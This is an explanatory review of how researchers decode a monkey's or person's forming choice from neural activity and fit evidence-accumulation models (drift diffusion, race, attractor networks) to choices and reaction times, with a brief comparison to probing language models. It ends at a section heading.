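# Decoding deliberation from neural population activity before a choice, and what carries over to neural networks

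## The task, the measurements and the vocabulary

Decoding deliberation means inferring, from recordings of brain activity, which option an animal or a person favours while the choice is still open. Shadlen and Kiani (2013), in *Decision Making as a Window on Cognition*, define a decision as a commitment to a proposition or a plan of action, based on information and the value of the possible outcomes. Behaviour shows the commitment but little of what precedes it. A monkey that looks left after one second may have favoured left the whole time, wavered, or decided in the first 300 milliseconds and then waited.

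For a long time psychologists could only infer deliberation from the choices people made and how long they took. Since the late 1980s neuroscientists have recorded from single neurons in monkeys as they choose, and they now record from hundreds of neurons at once, which is enough to follow a single decision as it forms. More recently, researchers have tried a similar approach with language models, looking inside the network for an answer it has not yet written.

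### One trial of the random-dot task

Most of the monkey evidence comes from one task. Anthony Movshon devised the display and William Newsome trained monkeys to judge it, according to the textbook chapter *Decision-Making and Consciousness* (2021). The monkey looks at a point in the middle of a screen. Two targets appear, usually on opposite sides. Then a patch of flickering dots appears, and the monkey judges which of two opposite directions the dots are drifting in. It answers with a saccade, a quick eye movement, to the target in that direction, and gets a drop of liquid if it is correct.

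The way the dots move makes the task difficult. Each dot lasts a few milliseconds, and about 40 milliseconds later the computer redraws it, either a small step along in the chosen direction or at a random place. Coherence is the share of dots that take the step. At 100% coherence, the whole patch moves one way. At 0%, every dot is redrawn at random and there is no right answer, so the experimenters reward a random half of the trials. At levels in between, hardly any dot takes two steps in a row, so the monkey cannot follow a single dot. It does better to combine weak evidence from across the patch and over time. This makes the decision slow for a perceptual task. It takes several hundred milliseconds, which is long enough to record neural activity while the monkey decides.

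In the reaction-time version, the monkey may answer whenever it is ready. Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen ran this version with two monkeys in 2002, and *BioE332 Lecture 2* (Boahen, 2013) reproduces their methods and results. The delay between the targets and the dots varied randomly around an average of 700 milliseconds so that the monkeys could not anticipate the dots. The dots vanished as soon as the monkey's eyes left the centre. The percentages below are calculated from the two animals' combined trial counts.

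| Coherence | Correct choices | Mean reaction time (correct trials) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no correct answer | 826 ms (all trials) |
| 3.2% | 64% | 806 ms |
| 6.4% | 78% | 758 ms |
| 12.8% | 94% | 675 ms |
| 25.6% | over 99% | 542 ms |
| 51.2% | 100% | 423 ms |

Roitman and Shadlen withheld the reward until at least 800 milliseconds after the dots appeared for one monkey, and 1,200 for the other, however early the answer came, so the monkeys had no reason to hurry. Their fast answers to strong motion therefore suggest that they responded when they had made up their minds. Besides deliberation, reaction time includes the time signals take to travel from the eye to the cortex and from the cortex to the muscles. Gold and Shadlen (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Decision Making*, put this non-deliberation time at 328 milliseconds in one data set, which would be most of a 423-millisecond response.

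In the fixed-duration version, the experimenter decides how long the dots stay on. Roitman and Shadlen showed them for one second, then made the monkey wait another 0.5 to 1.5 seconds until the central point went out, which was the signal to move. Shadlen and Newsome (1996), in *Motion perception*, used two seconds of dots and a delay of up to a second. The delay separates the decision from the eye movement, which helps researchers tell which of the two a neuron's activity goes with, but they can't see when the monkey made up its mind. Roitman and Shadlen's monkeys needed slightly weaker motion to reach 82% correct when they chose their own viewing time than when they had the full second, which hints that they may make up their minds well before the dots stop.

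Some laboratories have changed how the monkeys respond. In *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time* (Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues, 2021), monkeys reached for a target with the hand, which moves the activity of interest from the brain's eye-movement areas to its arm-movement areas. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026), monkeys made one saccade to a neutral target to show that they had finished deciding, and a later saccade to show what they had decided.

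### What deliberation means

Gold and Shadlen compare a decision to the work of a jury, which takes time to weigh the evidence before reaching a verdict. In Shadlen and Newsome's version, the sensory signals are the evidence heard in open court, deliberation is what happens in the jury room, and the movement is the announcement of the verdict. Deliberation is the interval in which further evidence can still alter the choice. It ends at commitment, after which the favoured option no longer changes and new evidence has little effect.

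This definition does not require the monkey to be aware of deliberating or to reason in steps. It does affect how every claim about early prediction should be interpreted. In a fixed-duration trial, if the choice can be decoded from activity recorded two seconds before the eyes move, the monkey may still have been deliberating at that point, or it may have decided a second earlier and been remembering its answer. The time between the prediction and the movement does not distinguish the two cases. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to find out whether the choice could still have changed.

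### Where the recordings come from

The evidence in the dot task comes largely from the middle temporal area (MT), a region of visual cortex where nearly every neuron prefers one direction of motion. The areas in which researchers have looked for the decision lie further along the path to movement, or assess what the options are worth:

- The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal lobe, receives signals from MT, sends its own to eye-movement areas, and contains neurons that keep firing while a monkey waits to make a planned saccade.
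- The frontal eye field (FEF), in the frontal lobe, helps to produce saccades, and a small electric current there will trigger one.
- The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, also drives saccades; damage to both it and the FEF abolishes most of them.
- The dorsal premotor cortex (PMd) prepares arm movements and works closely with the primary motor cortex, which helps to carry them out.
- The orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, carries signals about expected reward, and matters mainly for choices between things of different value.

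Researchers studied the movement areas because the monkey knows in advance that rightward motion calls for a look to the right, so a decision about motion is also a decision about where to look. This link also makes activity in these areas ambiguous, since it might reflect only a finished plan to move and not how the monkey arrived at that plan.

### Spikes, and why one neuron on one trial says little

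A neuron signals with spikes, brief electrical pulses that are all much alike but vary in number and timing. The firing rate is the number of spikes per second. In the LIP experiments, the researchers first find the part of the visual field that a neuron responds to, called its response field, and put one of the two targets there. The neuron should then fire more before the animal chooses that target than before it chooses the other.

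A neuron's average firing rate can differ between choices, but its spikes on a single trial are few and irregular, which makes the choice hard to decode. For example, a hypothetical neuron might fire 40 spikes per second when a monkey is going to choose right and 20 when it is going to choose left. In a 50-millisecond window, that is an average of two spikes before a rightward choice and one before a leftward choice. If spikes arrive at random around those averages, as they roughly do in cortex, the window will contain no spikes before about 14% of rightward choices and two or more before about 26% of leftward choices. An observer who saw only this window and answered "right" at two spikes or more would be correct on about 66% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

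Watching a neuron for longer improves the prediction, and some neurons predict the choice much better than this one. Shadlen and Newsome report that with the clearest LIP neurons, an experimenter could usually predict the monkey's choice just by listening to the spikes over a loudspeaker. The link between spikes and choice is much weaker in MT. Shadlen and Kiani report that a single MT neuron can distinguish the two directions of motion about as reliably as the whole monkey, yet its trial-to-trial variation correlates only slightly with the monkey's choice.

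One remedy is to repeat the trial many times and average the activity. Much of the field relies on the smooth firing rate this produces, but averaging removes whatever was specific to each trial. Diogo Peixoto and Jessica Verhein, in the Simons Foundation's *A Step Toward Mind Reading*, give the example of a chess player who considers several moves before touching a piece. An average over a hundred such games would show none of her hesitations.

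The other remedy is to record many neurons at once. This improves the estimate only up to a point, because neighbouring neurons share inputs and their irregularities tend to go in the same direction. Shadlen and Kiani put the limit for neurons with similar signals at 50 to 100 cells, beyond which adding more such neurons helps almost not at all. The signal-to-noise ratio is then only 2.5 to 3 times that of a single cell. Neurons within one area also differ considerably. *Laminar differences in decision-related neural activity in dorsal premotor cortex* found some cells whose firing varied with the choice, the difficulty and the reaction time, and others that were not involved until about 150 milliseconds before the arm moved. A plain average would mix the two kinds, so researchers give each neuron its own weight.

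### From spike counts to log odds

A linear decoder does this weighting. It multiplies each neuron's spike count by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

DV = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here z₁ is the first neuron's spike count in a short window, rescaled so that 0 is its average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The weight w₁ is positive if extra spikes from that neuron go with a rightward choice and negative if they go with a leftward one, and b accounts for any general preference for one side. The sum is the decoded decision variable (DV). Peixoto and colleagues computed it every 10 milliseconds from spike counts on 192 recording channels, using 50-millisecond windows.

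Researchers usually choose the weights so that the sum comes out in log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one choice divided by the probability of the other. The logistic function turns log odds back into a probability:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−DV))

A DV of 0 means right and left are equally likely, 1 means a 73% chance of right, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. Negative values give the same probabilities for left. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of right by e, about 2.7. Suppose three neurons have weights of 0.8, −0.6 and 0.1, the constant is zero, and on some trial their rescaled counts are 1.5, −1 and 2. The products are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The second is positive because that neuron has a negative weight and fired less than usual. The products add up to a DV of 2, so the decoder gives an 88% probability that the monkey will choose right.

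These odds are about which choice the monkey will make, not whether the dots are really moving to the right. Theories of decision-making also use log odds for the direction of motion, so the two are easy to confuse. On an error trial, a good decoder should give high odds for the wrong answer.

### Checking a decoder

A decoder with 192 weights can usually fit the choices perfectly when there are fewer trials than weights, even if the choices have been shuffled, but it will then predict new trials poorly. The standard safeguard is held-out testing, in which researchers fit the weights on some trials and measure accuracy on others. So and colleagues trained their decoders on the odd-numbered trials and tested them on the rest. Peixoto and colleagues trained theirs on data they had recorded earlier. In cross-validation, researchers divide the trials into several parts and hold out each part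 in turn, so every trial is used for testing once.

Decoding accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. If a monkey chooses two options equally often, chance level is 50%. If it chooses the right-hand option on 70% of trials, always predicting "right" is 70% accurate without any neural recording. The stimulus sets another baseline, which is easier to forget. At 51.2% coherence, Roitman and Shadlen's monkeys were always correct, so the direction of motion on the screen was enough to predict every choice. A decoder reveals something about the animal's state only to the extent that it predicts choices better than the stimulus does, which is why the weak and 0% coherence displays matter so much.

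### The counterparts in language models

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which is used here in place of spike counts. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they give a final answer, and researchers might look for deliberation while the model writes this text. A probe is a decoder for hidden states. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a weight and sums the results to get the log odds of one answer over another. Researchers can read every number in the network exactly and can rerun the same problem with one number changed, neither of which is possible with a monkey. They still have to test whether the answer is undetermined while the model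 writes its reasoning, as they do for a monkey watching dots.

### Predicting, representing and causing

A successful decoder shows that a choice can be predicted from some activity. The claims that this activity is the decision, or that it causes the choice, each need separate evidence.

Neural activity can predict a choice without being the decision itself. It might reflect the stimulus, a movement that is already settled, or a habit of looking left after a leftward reward. Even activity that tracks the deliberation accurately could be a copy of a process happening elsewhere. Shadlen and Newsome suggested from the beginning that LIP reflects the forming decision, but added that it may simply follow signals from wherever the decision starts. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* similarly uses activity in PMd and motor cortex to study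 the decision, whether or not these areas help to make it. Peixoto and colleagues call their decoded variable a proxy for the state of the decision in the brain.

Researchers argue that a signal represents the decision by testing whether it has the properties they expect of one. It should build up faster when the evidence is stronger, which a signal that only commands an eye movement would not be expected to do. It should also differ between left and right choices even at 0% coherence, when the display favours neither. Passing these tests makes the claim more plausible, but an accurate enough copy of the decision signal would pass them too.

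Researchers test whether neural activity affects a choice by changing that activity. Newsome and colleagues passed a weak current into MT, exciting perhaps 200 to 400 neurons with the same preferred direction, and the monkeys chose that direction more often. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, shifted choices by stimulating LIP. The MT result shows that affecting a choice, predicting it and being where the decision forms are separate properties. Single MT neurons predict the choice poorly, and MT seems to supply evidence to the decision without being where it forms, yet stimulating MT changes what the monkey chooses.

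A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. The current in MT had its largest effect when the motion was weak. *Decision-Making and Consciousness* points out that if Newsome had tested only easy displays, he would have found no effect and might have concluded that MT plays no part. An experimenter can nearly always affect only a fraction of the neurons involved, and the rest can be enough for an easy decision.

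## Drift-diffusion and race models fitted to choices and reaction times

Psychologists who had only choices and reaction times as data looked for a hidden process that could produce both. In most of their models, evidence accumulates until it reaches a bound. Neuroscientists later borrowed this idea, so much of what they have looked for in the brain is a quantity that psychologists first proposed to explain reaction times.

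### From a statistical test to drift diffusion

The most widely used model grew out of a statistical test. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently worked out when to stop collecting data and accept one of two hypotheses. Kvam (2024), in *The Tweedledum and Tweedledee of dynamic decisions*, illustrates the reasoning with urns. Someone draws balls from an urn, putting each one back, to find out whether it holds 55% red balls and 45% blue or the reverse. A red ball is 1.22 times as likely to come from the mostly red urn, so it adds 0.2 to the log odds in favour of that urn, while a blue ball subtracts 0.2.

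In Wald's test, the person draws balls until the log odds favour one urn by a preset amount, then names that urn. If the amount is 3, which corresponds to 95% certainty, one colour has to get 15 balls ahead, which takes about 136 draws on average. If the urns are 90% one colour and 10% the other, each ball shifts the log odds by 2.2, so a lead of two is enough and the average falls to between two and three draws. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer draws on average.

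The running total in this test is a decision variable, and the level at which drawing stops is a bound. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, trace how psychologists took the test over. Stone in 1960 and Laming in 1968 used a random walk of this kind to explain people's choices and reaction times, and Ratcliff in 1978 developed a version in which evidence arrives continuously. As the draws become smaller and more frequent, the walk turns into drift diffusion:

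dx = v dt + s dW, with x = 0 at the start

Here x is the decision variable and dx is its change over a very short time dt. The drift v is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the correct option. The term s dW is random noise with an average of 0 and a variance of s² dt. The decision ends when x reaches +A (the correct choice) or −A (the error). Without bounds, x after a time t would have an average of vt and a standard deviation of s√t. Accumulating evidence helps because looking four times as long gives four times the signal but only twice the noise.

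### Accuracy and decision time

Both of the model's main formulas follow from a short argument. An observer who knows how strong the evidence is, but not which way it points, can turn x into log odds by multiplying it by 2v/s². At the bound, the log odds are therefore 2vA/s², and the logistic function turns them into a probability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vA/s²))

For the mean decision time, note that x moves by v per second on average, so its average final position is v times the mean decision time. That final position is +A on a fraction P of trials and −A on the rest, which averages A(2P − 1). Dividing by v and filling in P gives:

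Mean decision time = (A/v) tanh(vA/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With s set to 1, three cases show what the formulas imply.

| Drift (v) | Bound (A) | Correct choices | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 62% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

Weaker evidence makes decisions slower and less accurate, whereas a higher bound makes them slower but more accurate. Reaction time alone therefore cannot show whether someone who responds slowly is facing a hard problem or being careful, but reaction time and accuracy together can. Even with no drift, noise eventually carries x to one of the bounds, after an average time of A²/s².

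The formulas also show that stopping at a bound saves time. With a drift of 1, an observer who always looked for the same length of time and then reported the sign of x would need 1.39 units of time to be right on 88% of trials. An observer with a bound needs 0.76 on average for the same accuracy, because clear trials end early and leave more time for the unclear ones.

To apply the model to the dot task, researchers usually assume that drift is proportional to coherence (v = k × coherence), with the same k for every difficulty. Data from Roitman and Shadlen's two monkeys give an idea of how much this explains. If the non-decision time, the part of the reaction time that is not deliberation, is Gold and Shadlen's 328 milliseconds, then the mean reaction time at 0% coherence fixes the bound at 0.71, and the one at 51.2% fixes k at 14.5, with time in seconds and s = 1. All the other numbers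 then follow from the formulas.

| Coherence | Correct, observed | Correct, calculated | Mean reaction time, observed | Mean reaction time, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 64% | 66% | 806 ms | 809 ms |
| 6.4% | 78% | 79% | 758 ms | 765 ms |
| 12.8% | 94% | 93% | 675 ms | 656 ms |
| 25.6% | over 99% | 99% | 542 ms | 516 ms |

The measured accuracies were not used to set the bound or k, yet the calculated accuracies are within about two percentage points of them. The calculated reaction times are up to 26 milliseconds too short at the higher coherences. A proper fit would adjust all the values together and use the whole spread of reaction times in each condition instead of two averages. This kind of agreement with the data is the main reason the model became standard, although a very different process can also produce it.

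### Non-decision time, bias and the speed of errors

Researchers usually cannot measure the non-decision time directly, so they estimate it along with the drift and the bound.

Bogacz and colleagues fitted the model to 20 adults who judged moving dots by pressing a key and earned a cent for each correct answer. The coherence stayed the same while the wait before the next trial varied, so the researchers let only the bound differ between conditions. In one participant's fit, the bound was 0.16 with a half-second wait, 0.22 with a two-second wait, and 0.26 with the short wait plus a 1.5-second penalty for each error. The higher bounds make sense, because hurrying gains less when the next trial is slow to arrive, and errors waste more time when they bring a delay. The non-decision time was 370 milliseconds. With these values, the formula above gives average deliberation times of roughly 140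 to 260 milliseconds, so deliberation took up less than half of this person's average reaction time.

A bias toward one option shifts the starting point. The bound +A now stands for a rightward choice. If right is the correct answer on 70% of trials, the log odds of right are 0.85 before any dots appear. With v = 1 and s = 1, an observer who took this into account would start at x = 0.42 instead of 0, and would need less evidence to choose right and more to choose left.

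The basic model predicts that errors take exactly as long as correct choices when x starts halfway between the bounds. This prediction often fails, with errors slower than correct choices in some data and faster in others. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* describes the usual fix, in which Ratcliff and his collaborators let the drift, the starting point and the non-decision time vary from trial to trial.

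Varying the drift from trial to trial makes errors slower than correct choices. Suppose that the drift is 1 on half the trials and 0.25 on the other half, perhaps because attention wanders, with the bound at 1. Most errors come from the trials with weak drift, which also tend to be slower. Errors then take 0.93 on average and correct choices 0.85. Varying the starting point makes errors faster, because many of them come from trials on which x started close to the wrong bound. In the participant described above, errors were faster than correct choices when the bound was lowest and slower when it was highest, and a single fit of the extended model reproduced both patterns. However, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, single out the variability of the drift as hard to estimate from data.

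### Urgency and collapsing bounds

With fixed bounds, an observer whose display gives almost no evidence keeps looking until noise pushes the accumulated total to a bound. Fixed bounds are the best policy if every trial is equally difficult, as in Wald's test, but usually the observer does not know how difficult a trial will be. Someone who has drawn 100 balls without either colour getting clearly ahead has probably been given the 55/45 urn, and may do better to guess and move on. Bounds that move closer together during the trial lead the observer to do this. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* explains that such collapsing bounds are the best policy when difficulty varies unpredictably and is sometimes high, or when there is a strict deadline.

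Urgency has the same effect on choices and reaction times as a collapsing bound, so behavior alone can't distinguish them. Suppose that separate totals for right and left each receive an extra amount u(t), which grows with time and does not depend on the dots. If x is the total for right before u(t) is added, right wins when x + u(t) reaches A, which is the same as x reaching A − u(t). Neural recordings might distinguish the two, since urgency should appear as activity that grows even at 0% coherence.

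In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2023) fitted two monkeys' choices and reaction times with a model that included urgency. One monkey's fit had a bound of 1.03 and an urgency term of 0.42, and the other's had a bound of 1.76 and an urgency term of 1.36. On these estimates, the second monkey needed more evidence to decide at first, but the amount it needed fell faster over time.

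A collapsing bound makes slow decisions less accurate than fast ones of the same difficulty, because the slow decisions end on weaker evidence. A model with fixed bounds predicts the same pattern if its drift rate varies from trial to trial, since the slow trials are then mostly the ones with poor evidence. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* gives this overlap in predictions as a main reason why the dominant models have kept their bounds fixed.

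Urgency-gating models give urgency a larger role. In these models, the observer accumulates little or no evidence, and a growing signal multiplies the most recent evidence until the product reaches a bound. Evans, Hawkins and colleagues (2017), in *The computations that support simple decision-making*, compared urgency gating with drift diffusion and found that the data favoured diffusion, with evidence accumulating and little of it decaying. This result counts against decisions based only on the latest evidence, but not against adding urgency to accumulated evidence, as the models fitted to the monkeys' data do.

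### Races between accumulators

A drift-diffusion model has one running score, so evidence for right is also evidence against left. A race model gives each option its own accumulator, and the first to reach its bound determines the choice. In the version Vickers proposed in 1970, the accumulators are independent, so a burst of evidence for right moves the right accumulator forward and leaves the left one where it was.

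Brown and Heathcote's linear ballistic accumulator is a simpler race model that is now widely used. As *Assessing the practical differences between model selection methods* describes it, there is no noise within a trial. Each accumulator rises in a straight line, and only its starting level and rate vary from trial to trial. For example, the left accumulator might start at 0.3 and rise by 1 per second, while the right one starts at 0.1 and rises by 1.5 per second. If the bound is 1, right overtakes left after 0.4 seconds and wins at 0.6 seconds. The starting levels and rates determine the winner from the start of the trial, whereas in drift diffusion the outcome also depends on noise that arises during the trial.

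So the two models have different implications for whether early prediction is possible even in principle. A good fit of the ballistic model is only weak evidence that it is possible, because the model's straight lines may be a simplification. *Linear Deterministic Accumulator Models of Simple Choice* (Heathcote and Love, 2012) presents them as an approximation for behaviour in which variation between trials matters much more than noise within them. Such models are appealing partly because they are easy to compute.

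Marius Usher and James McClelland's leaky competing accumulator (2001) is closer to what neurons might do. Activity leaks away over time, and each accumulator inhibits the other. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* sets it out for two options in this form, with the inputs here written I₁ and I₂:

dx₁ = (I₁ − kx₁ − wx₂) dt + s dW₁

dx₂ = (I₂ − kx₂ − wx₁) dt + s dW₂

The constant k is the strength of the leak and w the strength of the inhibition. In the full model, activity cannot fall below zero, as a firing rate cannot. As long as neither accumulator is at zero, subtracting the second equation from the first shows how the lead of option 1 develops:

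d(x₁ − x₂) = [(I₁ − I₂) + (w − k)(x₁ − x₂)] dt + noise

If inhibition and leak are equal, the term with w − k disappears and the lead follows ordinary drift diffusion. If the leak is stronger, old evidence fades and the latest evidence counts most. If inhibition is stronger, a small lead amplifies itself, so early evidence counts most and the choice becomes hard to reverse before either accumulator reaches its bound.

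For the model to behave much like diffusion, the two constants must match and the accumulators' total activity must settle quickly, because each accumulator has its own bound. When Bogacz and colleagues simulated the model, its accuracy and decision times were almost the same as those of diffusion with both constants at 100, but substantially different with both at 1. The extra realism makes the model harder to fit. According to *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making*, several of its parameters are difficult to recover in some experiments, even from data that the model itself generated.

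### Attractor networks

In 2002 Xiao-Jing Wang built a similar competition out of simulated spiking neurons. *Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making* (Albantakis and Deco, 2011) uses a version with 1,000 neurons, including a pool of 160 for each direction. A single neuron's voltage decays within milliseconds, but neurons within a pool excite one another strongly, so the pool can sustain its activity for the hundreds of milliseconds a decision takes. Both pools also excite a shared group of inhibitory neurons, which suppress both pools.

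When the simulated dots appear, the two pools at first fire at about the same rate. The network then moves toward one of two attractors, in which one pool fires fast and the other slowly, and it tends to stay there after the dots have gone. The network can therefore both make a choice and remember it, which fits the neurons in the lateral intraparietal area that keep firing while a monkey waits to move its eyes. In simple drift diffusion, x stops at the bound, and a separate mechanism has to store the choice.

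In 2006 Kong-Fatt Wong and Wang described the network using firing rates instead of individual spikes. Bogacz and colleagues show that a simplified network of this type behaves like drift diffusion if the excitation within each pool exactly cancels the decay of its activity and inhibition is strong and fast. They add that whether this balance holds in Wong and Wang's version can depend on the overall strength of the stimulus. The same network might then give early and late evidence equal weight for one display but amplify an early lead for another.

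### When a race becomes diffusion

A race model is equivalent to drift diffusion if its inputs are perfectly opposed. If each accumulator adds its own evidence and subtracts the other's in equal measure, whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Then x₂ = −x₁ at every moment, so a single number describes both. The left accumulator reaches A just when the right one falls to −A.

When the observer decides when to answer, independent accumulators never reduce to diffusion, and they need more time on average to reach the same accuracy. But if the experimenter sets the time and the observer picks the option whose accumulator is higher, only the difference between the accumulators matters, and Bogacz and colleagues show that the race is exactly as accurate as diffusion. Accuracy in a fixed-duration task therefore cannot be used to distinguish the two models, unless the observer stops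 accumulating before the dots end.

Many models fall between diffusion and an independent race. Steinemann and colleagues represented their monkeys' decisions as a race whose inputs had a correlation of −0.71, where −1 is diffusion and 0 is an independent race. Kvam describes the same range as an angle between the options, with diffusion at 180 degrees and independent accumulators at 90.

Race models have an advantage when there are more than two options. The single score in a standard drift-diffusion model shows how close an observer is to choosing left or right, but it can't also show how close they are to choosing a third option. A race model can include a third option by adding another accumulator. *CogFormer* (2026) uses a racing diffusion model with one noisy accumulator per option, and the first to finish sets the response time.

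### Changes of mind after the first decision

People sometimes start to respond and then switch, even though a bound is supposed to end deliberation. *Changes of mind in decision-making* (Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues, 2009) used a task designed to make these switches visible. Three people watched moving dots while holding a handle, and answered by moving it to a target 20 centimetres away on the left or right. They could start moving whenever they were ready, and the dots vanished as soon as the hand left its starting position. Each person did 1,500 test trials after at least 500 practice trials.

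On most trials the hand went straight to a target. On some it started toward one target, then curved to the other. The researchers counted a change of mind only if the path strayed far enough toward the first target. When they tested two of the participants with 100% coherence, where there was nothing to reconsider, only 2 of 400 trials met the criterion, and both looked like lapses.

Changes of mind were uncommon in Resulaj and colleagues' data, with the frequencies of corrections and new errors each below 20% at every coherence for every participant. Most changes corrected a wrong first choice, so all three participants ended up more accurate than they had been when their hands began to move. Corrections were most frequent at intermediate coherences, because there was little good evidence to prompt them at low coherence and there were few errors to correct at high coherence.

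Resulaj and colleagues argue that people could improve on a decision after the dots had gone because some of the motion information had not yet reached the decision process when they first decided. They estimated the non-decision time at 300 to 400 milliseconds. In monkeys, about 200 milliseconds pass before motion on the screen affects the accumulating signal, and another 80 or so pass between the decision and the movement. Since the dots stayed on until the hand moved, the last few hundred milliseconds of motion came too late for the first decision but were available for a second one.

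The researchers tested this using fluctuations in the dots' motion. Even at a fixed coherence, random dots drift slightly more to the left at some moments and to the right at others. Fluctuations at the beginning of the display tended to favour the first choice, while those in the last few hundred milliseconds were almost unrelated to it. On trials with a change of mind, however, the late fluctuations tended to favour the final choice. That pattern is hard to explain if people were reconsidering old evidence or correcting a mistaken hand movement.

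In the model that Resulaj and colleagues fitted, the accumulated evidence, x, keeps changing after it reaches the first bound. The choice reverses if x then reaches a second bound before a deadline, and otherwise the first choice stands. For all three participants, the second bound was on the other option's side of zero, so a change of mind required the total evidence to switch sign. A model in which people used all the remaining evidence and chose by the sign of the total predicted too many changes, and predicted them too late in the movement. The researchers suspect that the effort of reversing the hand's direction makes people reluctant to switch.

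An example with round numbers shows why changes of mind are rare and usually correct a mistake. Suppose the drift, the first bound and the noise are all 1, and a change requires x to travel back 1.5 within 350 milliseconds. The late evidence then overturns about 4% of wrong first choices and only 0.2% of correct ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers controlled when people made their first choice by having them start moving on a beep, and late evidence again explained the changes of mind. When two participants took more time over the original task, their first choices became more accurate and they changed their minds less, as expected with a higher first bound.

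In these results, reaching a bound was enough to start the hand moving, but the commitment was not final, because further evidence could still change the choice. Monkeys that answer with a saccade may also change their minds after reaching a bound, but their behaviour would not show it because a saccade is too quick to redirect.

The experiment does not establish that diffusion is the underlying process, because Albantakis and Deco reproduced the accuracy, reaction times and pattern of changes of mind with a hand-tuned attractor network. They counted a decision when one pool of neurons reached 44 spikes per second, before the network had settled into an attractor, and a change of mind if the other pool then reached that rate within 380 milliseconds. The network switched from a wrong choice to the right one slightly more often than people did, and from right to wrong slightly less often.

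### What a good fit leaves undecided

A fitted model predicts how often a person or monkey will be correct in each condition and how the reaction times will be distributed. Such fitting has become routine. For example, Huang and colleagues' software uses one neural network, trained in about a day, to fit more than 14 billion variants of three kinds of accumulation model. Its fits reproduced the main patterns in several experiments but tended to be inaccurate for slow responses. The typical error in reaction time was 15 milliseconds for a race model in one task and 110 milliseconds for a drift-diffusion model in another.

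For a single trial at 0% coherence, an unbiased model gives a 50% chance of each choice and a wide range of possible reaction times. A better fit would not change this, because the model attributes the outcome to noise that the choice and reaction time reveal only afterwards. Knowing x during the trial would make the choice much easier to predict. With no drift, the chance of ending at the right-hand bound is (A + x)/2A, which is 75% when x is halfway to that bound. This gives neuroscientists a reason to look for x in the brain, since the model cannot provide its value on a particular trial.

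A good fit also does not show that x exists. *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* (Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a strategy called extrema detection, in which the observer does not accumulate evidence. The observer looks at one brief sample of evidence after another, discards the weak ones, and answers as soon as a single sample is strong enough. Stronger motion produces a decisive sample sooner, and that sample more often points the right way, so responses are faster and more accurate, just as in drift diffusion.

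Stine and colleagues simulated choices and reaction times using extrema detection, then fitted drift diffusion to the mean reaction times alone. The fit predicted the accuracies almost perfectly, although the simulated choices involved no accumulation of evidence. This is the same kind of success as the calculation for Roitman and Shadlen's monkeys. The two strategies also produced reaction-time distributions with similar shapes. But if a monkey used extrema detection, there would be no growing preference to decode, as there would be under drift diffusion, and the choice would be unpredictable until the decisive sample arrived.

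Extrema detection can imitate accumulation if two fitted parameters take different values. Because it discards most of the evidence, it needs a higher signal-to-noise ratio to be as accurate. For one human participant, the ratio had to be more than six times as high as under accumulation. Extrema detection also implies shorter deliberation, so the non-decision time has to be 50 to 150 milliseconds longer to produce the same reaction times. Experimenters normally estimate both parameters from the fit, so both can take whatever values the imitation requires.

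More trials make it easier to tell the two strategies apart, but many are needed. Stine and colleagues simulated 600 experiments, half with each strategy, and tested whether a statistical comparison could identify the right one. With 120 trials per experiment, 181 of 200 comparisons gave no strong support to either. With 1,200 trials, 63 of 200 were still inconclusive. With 12,000, all but one strongly favoured the correct model.

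A better experiment helped distinguish the models more than extra trials did. Stine and colleagues had six people respond as fast as they could to completely coherent motion, which gave a direct estimate of the non-decision time. The same people also judged dots that the experimenters switched off at various times, and the models had to use the same signal-to-noise ratio for both versions of the task. Extrema detection failed for all six people. Accumulation did very well for three and less well for the others. A further analysis that allowed for leaky accumulation confirmed that all but one combined evidence over a prolonged period.

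*Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* extends this conclusion to monkeys and rats as well as people, using tasks in which the evidence came in separate samples. Very strong samples did not have the outsized influence on choices that extrema detection predicts. Together, the two studies make a good case that animals and people usually accumulate evidence in such tasks. That case depends on tests designed to rule out the alternative, and most published fits include no such test.

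Models that all assume accumulation are also hard to tell apart. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Time-varying boundaries for diffusion models of decision making and response time*, worked out how a diffusion model's bounds must change over time to match an accumulator model. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* found that, in choices between options of different value, combined changes in drift and bound could be mistaken for a collapsing bound.

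Kvam measured the difficulty by training a neural network on 200,000 simulated participants, half generated by a diffusion model and half by a race model. Given between 20 and 200 trials from a single condition, the network identified the right model 74 to 81% of the time. It was right more than 98% of the time when the design varied how clear the stimulus was, how well it matched the options and how similar the options were to each other. Even then, the network classified a participant's whole set of trials and could not identify what had happened on any one trial.

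## Firing rates averaged over many trials

In the 1990s, neuroscientists found monkey neurons whose firing rates change much like the decision variable in the accumulation models. To see the resemblance, they had to average each neuron's activity over many trials, and they usually averaged over dozens of neurons as well.

### A growing preference in LIP

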